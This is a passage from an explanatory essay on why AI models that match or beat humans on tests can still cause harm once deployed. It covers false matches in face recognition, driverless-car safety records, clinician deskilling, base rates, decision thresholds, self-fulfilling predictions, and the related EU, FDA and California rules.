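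Local validity is a good defence of a model only if someone has tested the model locally, and small hospitals will struggle to do that. If a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a year and the model catches 30, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Such hospitals would need to pool their data with similar ones or wait several years, by which time the software may have changed. Larger hospitals often don't check either. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most AI tools in clinical use are never systematically re-evaluated. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for monitoring after release.

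### Face recognition: two photographs

Face recognition has a better claim to superhuman performance than sepsis prediction. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people and algorithms could tell if two photographs showed the same person, using 20 difficult pairs. The 57 forensic examiners, who compare faces for a living and sometimes testify in court, had three months and could use their usual tools. Their median AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.68 for students. The best of four algorithms scored 0.96.

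The algorithm's lead over the typical examiner is small for a test of 20 pairs, and some examiners did better than the algorithm. More usefully, combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's usually gave a perfect score, which was better than combining two examiners' judgements. The examiners and the algorithm made different mistakes, and the examiners had judged the pairs without seeing the algorithm's answers.

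Algorithms have improved a great deal since then. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the standard tests, including searches of a database of 12 million people. Japan's NEC reported an error rate of 0.07% on that search in 2025. If that rate counts failures to find people who are in the database, as NIST's main measure does, the program missed about seven of every 10,000 such people. In August 2026 a French competitor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced that it ranked first in most of NIST's search tests, including all those on mugshots.

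NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came mostly from mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Security cameras rarely record suspects under such conditions.

### One photograph against millions

Even with good photographs, searching a database is riskier than comparing two pictures, because each search makes so many comparisons. If a program wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*, and the database holds *N* other people, then

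expected false matches = *f* × *N*

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

The second formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. If *f* is one in a million, a search of 250,000 mugshots has a 22% chance of producing at least one false match. A search of 12 million produces 12 false matches on average and is almost certain to produce at least one.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches of the smaller database, the culprit is in it half the time, and the program always finds a culprit who is there. Any match is false when the culprit isn't in the database. The searches would produce 500 true matches and about 250 false ones, so a program that errs once in a million comparisons would name the wrong person in about a third of its matches.

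A stricter threshold reduces false matches, but police investigations often use no threshold. NIST distinguishes "identification", in which a match must score above a threshold, from "investigation", in which the threshold is zero and the program returns the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. An investigator then gets a list of candidates even if the culprit has never been photographed.

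The people on that list are there because they look like the suspect, so an officer who compares the two photographs and sees a resemblance learns almost nothing new. Confirming a match by eye is therefore dangerous. A larger database increases the danger because it is more likely to contain a very good lookalike.

### From lead to arrest

Police departments' own rules usually treat a facial recognition match as a lead that needs other evidence. In most of the documented wrongful arrests, officers did not look for any. Yu and Wessler list 14 people wrongfully arrested in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against police use of facial recognition. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police were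 looking for. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail over bank frauds there. A bank's investigator had passed her name to police in three counties, and police in two of them learned only that someone had "recognized" her.

In at least seven of the cases, police put the match into a photo lineup. A witness will tend to pick a lookalike chosen by a computer over five people chosen as fillers. Christopher Gatlin's case shows how little evidence the lineup may add. St. Louis detectives searched more than 250,000 mugshots using a blurred image of a man in a hood and a medical mask. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*, the victim had a brain injury and had repeatedly told police he couldn't remember his attackers. He leaned towards another man in the lineup until an officer encouraged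 him to consider details such as complexion and clothing. Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail. He says the police used Amazon's software. Amazon replied that its terms forbid using its face comparison feature in criminal investigations and that it doesn't know how the police used it.

Two police departments in North Dakota responded differently to the same false facial recognition match. In 2025, a search using Clearview AI's software linked Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, to a series of bank thefts. According to her lawsuit, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. Fargo police obtained a warrant, and she spent more than five months in custody. Fargo has since acknowledged errors in its investigation.

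Nobody knows how common such arrests are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* lists at least nine in the United States as of March 2026, and Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre, had counted at least 16 by that September. Both counts are minimums. The ACLU's list omits Kylese Perryman, whose case CBS News reported in *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology*. According to the AI Incident Database, the Washington Post found that police did not always tell defendants they had used the technology. The number of searches is also unknown, so even a complete count of arrests would not give an error rate. The lists also exclude crimes that police solved with a correct match.

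Most of the people on these lists are Black. Yu and Wessler cite studies in which the technology produced more false matches for people of colour, women, and the young and old. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups in NIST's tests. Better algorithms would help, but one that had the same error rates for every group would still return lookalikes, whom officers could wrongly arrest.

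Under a legal settlement, Detroit police can no longer request a warrant based only on a face recognition match and a photo lineup. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a wrongfully arrested man's suit against a detective to proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

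### Driverless cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the strongest record of any deployed system. Its cars use learned models to recognise their surroundings and predict where other road users will go. No human driver is on board to correct mistakes, so the record measures the system's own performance far more directly than a trial of doctors using a chatbot measures the chatbot's.

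*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, with a confidence interval from 39% to 99%.

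The researchers all worked for Waymo, so their choice of human benchmark needs scrutiny. They based it on police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. They left out motorways, where its taxis carried few passengers at the time, and adjusted for the parts of each city where the cars drove most. They also raised the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report every minor crash to the police. That adjustment favours Waymo, but it is far too small to explain a reduction of 80% or more.

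The benchmark is the average of everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. A sober, careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. A 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly tested this. Waymo had two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with 26 expected for human drivers. It still had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent-model cars. Insurance claims depend on who was liable, so this comparison also excludes most crashes that other drivers caused.

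Outsiders can check part of the evidence, since American companies must report driverless-car crashes to the federal government. The journalist Timothy B. Lee read the reports of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that other road users had caused most of them. But the mileage needed to compute a crash rate comes from Waymo.

Deaths are too rare to measure in any of these comparisons. American roads see about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles of typical driving would produce fewer than one death on average.

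Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 occasions on which Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, five of them after the company had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo issued a recall in December, which consisted of another software update. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation into the school-bus incidents. The same month, federal safety regulators opened another after a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and estimated using its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

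Waymo's injury rate is still lower than that of human drivers, but a car can be much safer than people on average and still make a mistake that few teenagers taught the rules about school buses would make. Every car in the fleet can make the same mistake until the software changes. The record applies only to Waymo's cars in the cities and conditions where they have driven, and other companies' driverless cars will need records of their own.

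### What happens to the doctors

Unlike Waymo, which removes the driver, hospitals usually leave a doctor in charge. Working with a model may change how well the doctor performs without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. From late 2021 the centres had an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, but doctors still did many examinations without it.

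The researchers compared those unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the system arrived. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to search without help. One explanation is that they had come to expect the system to point things out and searched less carefully when it was off.

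A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Different patients came in the two periods, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. The centres were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with AI, up from 795, and doctors miss more when they are hurried.

The examinations with AI give another reason to doubt that lost skill explains all of the six-point drop. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% when they had worked without AI earlier. Chance could explain that gap, but if the system helps at all, the result suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that something else at the centres had changed.

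Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors' attention may have changed more than their ability, and a reminder might restore that attention. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the system for some months, then having all of them examine similar patients unaided.

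## From predictive accuracy to a sound decision

When a colonoscopy system marks a possible growth on the screen, the doctor still has to decide whether to remove it. The right choice depends on how often such marks turn out to be adenomas, how the harm of a needless removal compares with that of a missed tumour, and whether the patient resembles those in the training data. A detection score leaves out most of this, so a model can outscore every doctor in a hospital and still lead to worse decisions than they would have made without it.

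### Rare diseases and false alarms

Suppose a model screens 100,000 people for a disease that 0.5% of them have, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 450 of the 500 people who are ill. It also flags 5% of the 99,500 who are healthy, which is 4,975 people. Only 450 of its 5,425 alarms are true, or about 8%. In general,

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

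where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have it, 67% of the same model's alarms would be true. A reader study with an unusually high proportion of cancers therefore makes an alarm look more trustworthy than it will be in screening, even if sensitivity and specificity carry over exactly.

In the screening example, a test that caught every sick person would raise the share of true alarms only from 8% to 9%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% instead would increase that share to 31%, because nearly all the alarms come from healthy people.

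A second test helps too, if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the 5,425 flagged people took a second test with the same sensitivity and specificity but independent errors. It would flag 405 of the sick and about 249 of the healthy, so 62% of the people it flagged would be sick. Searching millions of mugshots produces so many false matches for the same reason the first test produces so many false alarms, which is that almost everyone checked is not the person being sought.

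Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the hospital does with the flagged scans. If a radiologist takes a second look at each flagged scan, the hospital does about 12 extra readings for each case it finds. If a surgeon operates on everyone flagged, 11 people have needless surgery for each one who needed it.

### The costs of the two errors

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease, *F* the harm of treating someone who is healthy, and *M* the harm of failing to treat someone who is ill. Treating patients with this probability causes an average harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and leaving them untreated causes *p* × *M*. Treatment does less harm when

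(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed case is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability threshold for treatment is 1/20, or 5%, so alarms that are right 8% of the time justify treatment. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the same alarms don't justify it.

This rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the real ones. A model with a high AUC can still give a 10% risk to people whose real risk is 3%, and a doctor who treats anyone above a 5% risk will then treat all of them and do more harm than good.

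Accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally, so it can favour the model that does more harm. Suppose two models each assess 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 40 | 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 20 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 90% |
| Total harm (10 per miss, 1 per false alarm) | 420 | 190 |

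Model A is more accurate but does more than twice as much harm. Model B is the better choice whenever a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

Model A's threshold may be too high, and lowering it might catch more of the sick patients. A fair comparison would run each model at the threshold that best balances the harm of missed cases against the harm of false alarms. Comparing AUCs isn't a substitute, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no clinic would use.

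We can't determine from data how bad each kind of error is. If a court jails every defendant with more than a 20% chance of missing a hearing, it treats one missed hearing as equal in harm to jailing four people who would have attended. Many defendants would disagree with that weighting. A vendor that sets a default threshold for its risk score has already made this judgement, and the court may not notice.

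### Unfamiliar cases

A model's score also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the cases that resemble its training data and 60% of those that don't, while a doctor is right on 88% and 85%. If a share *u* of the cases is unfamiliar, their accuracies in per cent are

model = 95 − 35*u*, and doctor = 88 − 3*u*

The two are equally accurate when 32*u* = 7, so the model is more accurate only while fewer than about 22% of cases are unfamiliar. On a test set with 5% unfamiliar cases, the model would score 93.3% and the doctor 87.9%, a clearly superhuman result. At a hospital where 30% are unfamiliar, the model would score 84.5% and the doctor 87.1%.

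These figures are invented, but the pattern resembles what Shankar and colleagues found with the recollected ImageNet photographs.

The model loses its advantage at a lower share of unfamiliar cases if mistakes on those cases do more harm, for instance because a rare illness is harder to treat later. If each such mistake counts three times as much as a mistake on a familiar case, the break-even point falls from 22% to about 8.5%. Few hospitals could tell whether their own share is above or below that. They can count the patients scanned on a new machine, but not those who differ from the training data in ways nobody has noticed.

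### Failures too rare to see in a test

Some failures are unacceptable even at a very low rate, such as a dosing program recommending a fatal amount. Suppose a hospital wants to be sure that a program fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the hospital needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

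0.9999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

It therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, which is roughly three divided by the hospital's limit on the failure rate. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, or 30 times that limit.

One failure during the test raises the number of cases required to about 47,000. Even a program with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 cases.

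The test cases also have to resemble those the program will be used on, and someone has to know the right answer to each. Results from thirty thousand patients at one hospital are weak evidence about a failure that another hospital's equipment would trigger. Strictly, the count of test cases has to start again after each update, because the new version may fail where the old one did not.

At national scale, even a program that meets the limit can harm many people. If it handles ten million cases a year and fails in 1 in 10,000, it will harm up to 1,000 people a year.

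### One mistake in every hospital

Suppose a patient with an unusual cancer visits three hospitals. If the doctor at each has a 20% chance of missing it, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. Now suppose all three hospitals replace the doctor with the same model, which misses only 10% of such cancers. If the model misses this patient's cancer once, it will miss it again at the other hospitals, so the chance that nobody finds it is 10%. The model is half as likely as a doctor to miss the cancer on any one visit, but the patient is 12.5 times as likely to go undiagnosed.

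Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, and it also affects people who apply for loans or jobs. When ten banks each judge applicants differently, someone wrongly refused by one bank can try another. If all ten buy the same credit score, a single error in that score can lead all of them to refuse the same person.

The real difference is smaller than in the example, because doctors' mistakes aren't fully independent. Buying models from different companies may not make their errors independent either, since different language models' forecasts tended to be wrong together in Li and colleagues' tests.

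One advantage of a shared fault is that the developer can correct it everywhere at once, but the developer has to find it first, and the correction has to work. Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the company updated their software to prevent this.

### The asthma patients who did well

A model can also mislead when its predictions are correct. In the 1990s, American researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

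Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and that care more than offset the added risk. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps other dangerous ones that nobody could see, so the team chose a less accurate but more readable model for use with patients. Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, recounted the episode with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

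Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, while 5% of those with asthma die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on the old records, in which they received intensive care. If a hospital uses that figure to send 1,000 of them home, 200 will die instead of 50. Tests on held-back records wouldn't reveal the danger, nor would tests at another hospital that puts asthma patients in intensive care.

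The model predicts what happens to patients under the care they usually get, but the hospital needs to know what would happen if it changed that care. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, recommend models that estimate a patient's outcome under a particular treatment. These are harder to build because each patient gets only one course of treatment. The outcome under the alternative is never observed, just as no one observes what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers can estimate it from a randomised trial of the treatment, but many treatments have had no trial large enough to show which patients benefit.

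### Predictions that change what they predict

In the pneumonia example, past treatment distorted the records. A prediction can also change the outcome it is meant to predict, which the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues call performative prediction. For example, a credit score can affect whether someone repays a loan.

Suppose a bank charges more interest to borrowers who seem more likely to default, and the extra cost makes some of them default. In one group, 10% would default at the basic rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the share who default. The bank first predicts 10%, but 15% default. It retrains the model on these results and predicts 15%, but 17.5% default. After more rounds, the prediction settles at 20%, and 20% of borrowers default.

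By then the model is perfectly calibrated, but higher interest has caused half of the defaults. If each point of predicted risk added more than one point to the default rate, the prediction would keep rising with each retraining instead of settling.

Perdomo and colleagues studied when repeated retraining produces a stable model, and when that model is the most accurate one available. Even the most accurate model may not be good for borrowers, because the bank could reduce its prediction errors by making defaults easier to predict.

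Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a single deployment can do harm. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

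Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and radiotherapy helps only the second group.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive after six months, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 patients lose their chance of living six months, yet the model's AUC rises. The model had ranked patients with fast-growing tumours as more likely to die, and the policy made them even more likely to die. Anyone who checked only the AUC would think the model had improved.

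This example is hypothetical, and the mathematical results cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody. In simulations, such harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't document a hospital where this has happened, but they point out that doctors already use some scores this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. If the treatment would have helped some of those patients, doctors could not tell from how accurately the score predicts death.

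### People have these problems too

A defender of the models can answer that nearly all of this applies to people too. Doctors also raise false alarms about rare diseases and meet unfamiliar cases. A doctor who stops treatment because they believe a patient is dying rarely finds out whether they were wrong. New radiologists aren't asked to read 30,000 mammograms without an error either, which would take six years at 5,000 a year.

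Refusing a better model also causes deaths. Suppose a country's doctors miss 2,000 cancers a year and a model would cut that to 1,600. If a regulator waits three years for better evidence, doctors will miss 1,200 more cancers than they would have with the model. If the model has an 80% chance of being that good and a 20% chance of adding 400 misses a year, adopting it immediately would prevent an average of 720 misses over the three years. The harm from waiting is easier to overlook, because the patients never learn that a model would have found their cancer.

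This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it depends on where the 80% comes from. A reader study can't establish that figure, because a model that outscores doctors may not help them much, as in Goh and colleagues' trial of GPT-4. The same argument would have supported the pneumonia network, which was the most accurate model in its comparison.

The regulator could also introduce the model at a random half of the clinics. That would give up half of the expected benefit in the meantime, or 360 prevented misses, but would also halve the damage if the model turns out to be harmful. The regulator would learn whether the model helps or harms, and could stop early if the results are bad.

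### Leaving some cases to people

A developer can also let a model abstain, which means referring a case to a person when the model is uncertain. Suppose 20% of the cases in the earlier example are unfamiliar. The model alone is right on 88% of cases and the doctor alone on 87.4%. If the model handled the familiar cases and the doctor the unfamiliar ones, together they would be right on 93%.

That requires the model to detect which cases are unfamiliar. If it refers only half of them, and needlessly refers 10% of the familiar ones, accuracy falls to 89.9% and most of the gain disappears. A model's confidence is an unreliable guide to which cases it should refer. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as the lettering on the X-rays DeGrave and colleagues studied, can give a wrong answer with high confidence and not refer the case.

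When a model abstains, the cases referred to the doctor are likely to be difficult, so the doctor may be less accurate on them than in earlier tests. Doctors who no longer see ordinary cases may also get out of practice. Seeing the model's tentative answer may make them do worse, as it did for radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, so it may be better to refer cases without showing it.

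Finally, abstention can inflate accuracy. A model that answers only the easiest half of cases might be right on 99% of them, so that figure is of little use without the share of cases the model referred. That share can also differ between groups. If a skin cancer model was trained mostly on pale skin and referred most patients with dark skin, it might make few mistakes about them, but they would wait longer for a diagnosis.

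### Checking locally and watching afterwards

Before a hospital relies on a model, it can run the model on its own patients without showing anyone the predictions, then compare the predictions with what happens. This can reveal that the model ranks patients less accurately because the hospital uses a different scanner, or that the vendor's threshold would produce too many alarms.

But a hospital with 3,000 relevant patients a year would need ten years to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A silent test also leaves treatment unchanged, so the pneumonia model would pass it. Asthma patients would still go to intensive care and recover, as the model predicted.

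Monitoring a model after it goes into use avoids this problem, but changes in its AUC can be hard to interpret. In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze, the meaning of a rise or fall depends on who gets the treatment and what the hospital did before. A hospital could therefore be wrong to take a falling AUC as failure or a rising one as success.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
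|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

The top row includes the effect that Ansari and colleagues simulated, in which successful treatment of flagged patients lowers the AUC. A hospital that dropped the model because its AUC fell would then be withdrawing something that helped patients. In real hospitals, the AUC can also fall because the patients have changed or the model never suited them, and readers can't tell from the table which of these causes is responsible.

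Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved anyone's outcome, because either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have flagged the model, which predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% survived. But the check would also flag a model that saved lives, so staff would still have to find out whether patients were doing better or worse.

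Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to track changes in treatment and in patients' health, as well as predictive scores. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can catch some harms, but they prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors or other carers and compares their patients with the patients of those who didn't get it.

### What the law requires in Europe

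The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

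The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must state in the instructions how accurate the systems are and how they measured this. The article sets no minimum score and doesn't require a comparison with people. It leaves the details of measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is supposed to encourage.

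A stated accuracy is useful, but to work out how many alarms will be true, a hospital needs the system's sensitivity and specificity and the proportion of its own patients who are sick. Article 15 also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale. That requirement would not cover a fixed model that led a hospital to withdraw radiotherapy from the wrong patients.

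Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the legal duty to make awareness of over-reliance possible will achieve much as it stands. That duty falls on the provider, although over-reliance happens in the hospital or office that uses the system and depends partly on how that organisation works. Users have a separate duty to assign oversight to competent people. It is also hard to prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, because in many cases nobody can say what an unbiased decision would have been. They suggest that the technical standards for the law should refer to current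 research on how people use AI, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

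Systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private company could keep using an old hiring model indefinitely without meeting either article.

### The FDA's evidence and California's human reviewer

In the United States, many medical devices reach the market because the manufacturer has shown that they are as safe and effective as a device already on sale. This doesn't always require a study of clinical performance, and some of the AI devices in Ren and colleagues' recall figures had none. The FDA's 2021 guiding principles for machine learning go further but aren't binding. Under them, developers should keep test data separate from training data, test under clinically relevant conditions, and assess the person and the model as a team.

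The FDA's non-binding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), sets out what manufacturers should submit for AI devices. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that it also covers how to design, deploy and maintain them. The FDA has placed the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance.

Under the FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes in its original application and, if the agency accepts the plan, make them later without applying again each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications will still need a new application.

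Such plans let patients benefit from improvements sooner, but they put more weight on the manufacturer's own tests. Those tests may miss what matters. For example, the newer version of Transpara had a higher AUC but was no better at flagging interval cancers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also object that the FDA's monitoring principles seem to focus on predictive performance, which would not have exposed the harm in their radiotherapy example.

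California instead restricts how employers make the decision and sets no standard for the model. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, the law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers scores and recommendations from statistical models as well as newer AI. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

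The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers and workers will probably dispute its meaning in court. The reviewer may also corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. Suppose a warehouse's software gives a worker a low productivity score because a faulty scanner missed half of the worker's parcels. A reviewer who checks only the scanner's records will find that they support the score, much as a police officer finds that a lookalike resembles the suspect. The law allows but doesn't require better checks, such as personnel files, witness interviews or the work itself.

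SB 947 is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Another of the new laws forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions, with an exception for safety. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a third law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

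These laws apply however accurate the system is. If a model were better than managers at identifying who should lose their job, human review might make the decisions less accurate, as it often did in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. But the review would still give the worker with the faulty scanner information that a more accurate score would not. The employer has to say in writing that it relied mainly on the system and name someone the worker can contact, and the worker can ask for a description of the data.
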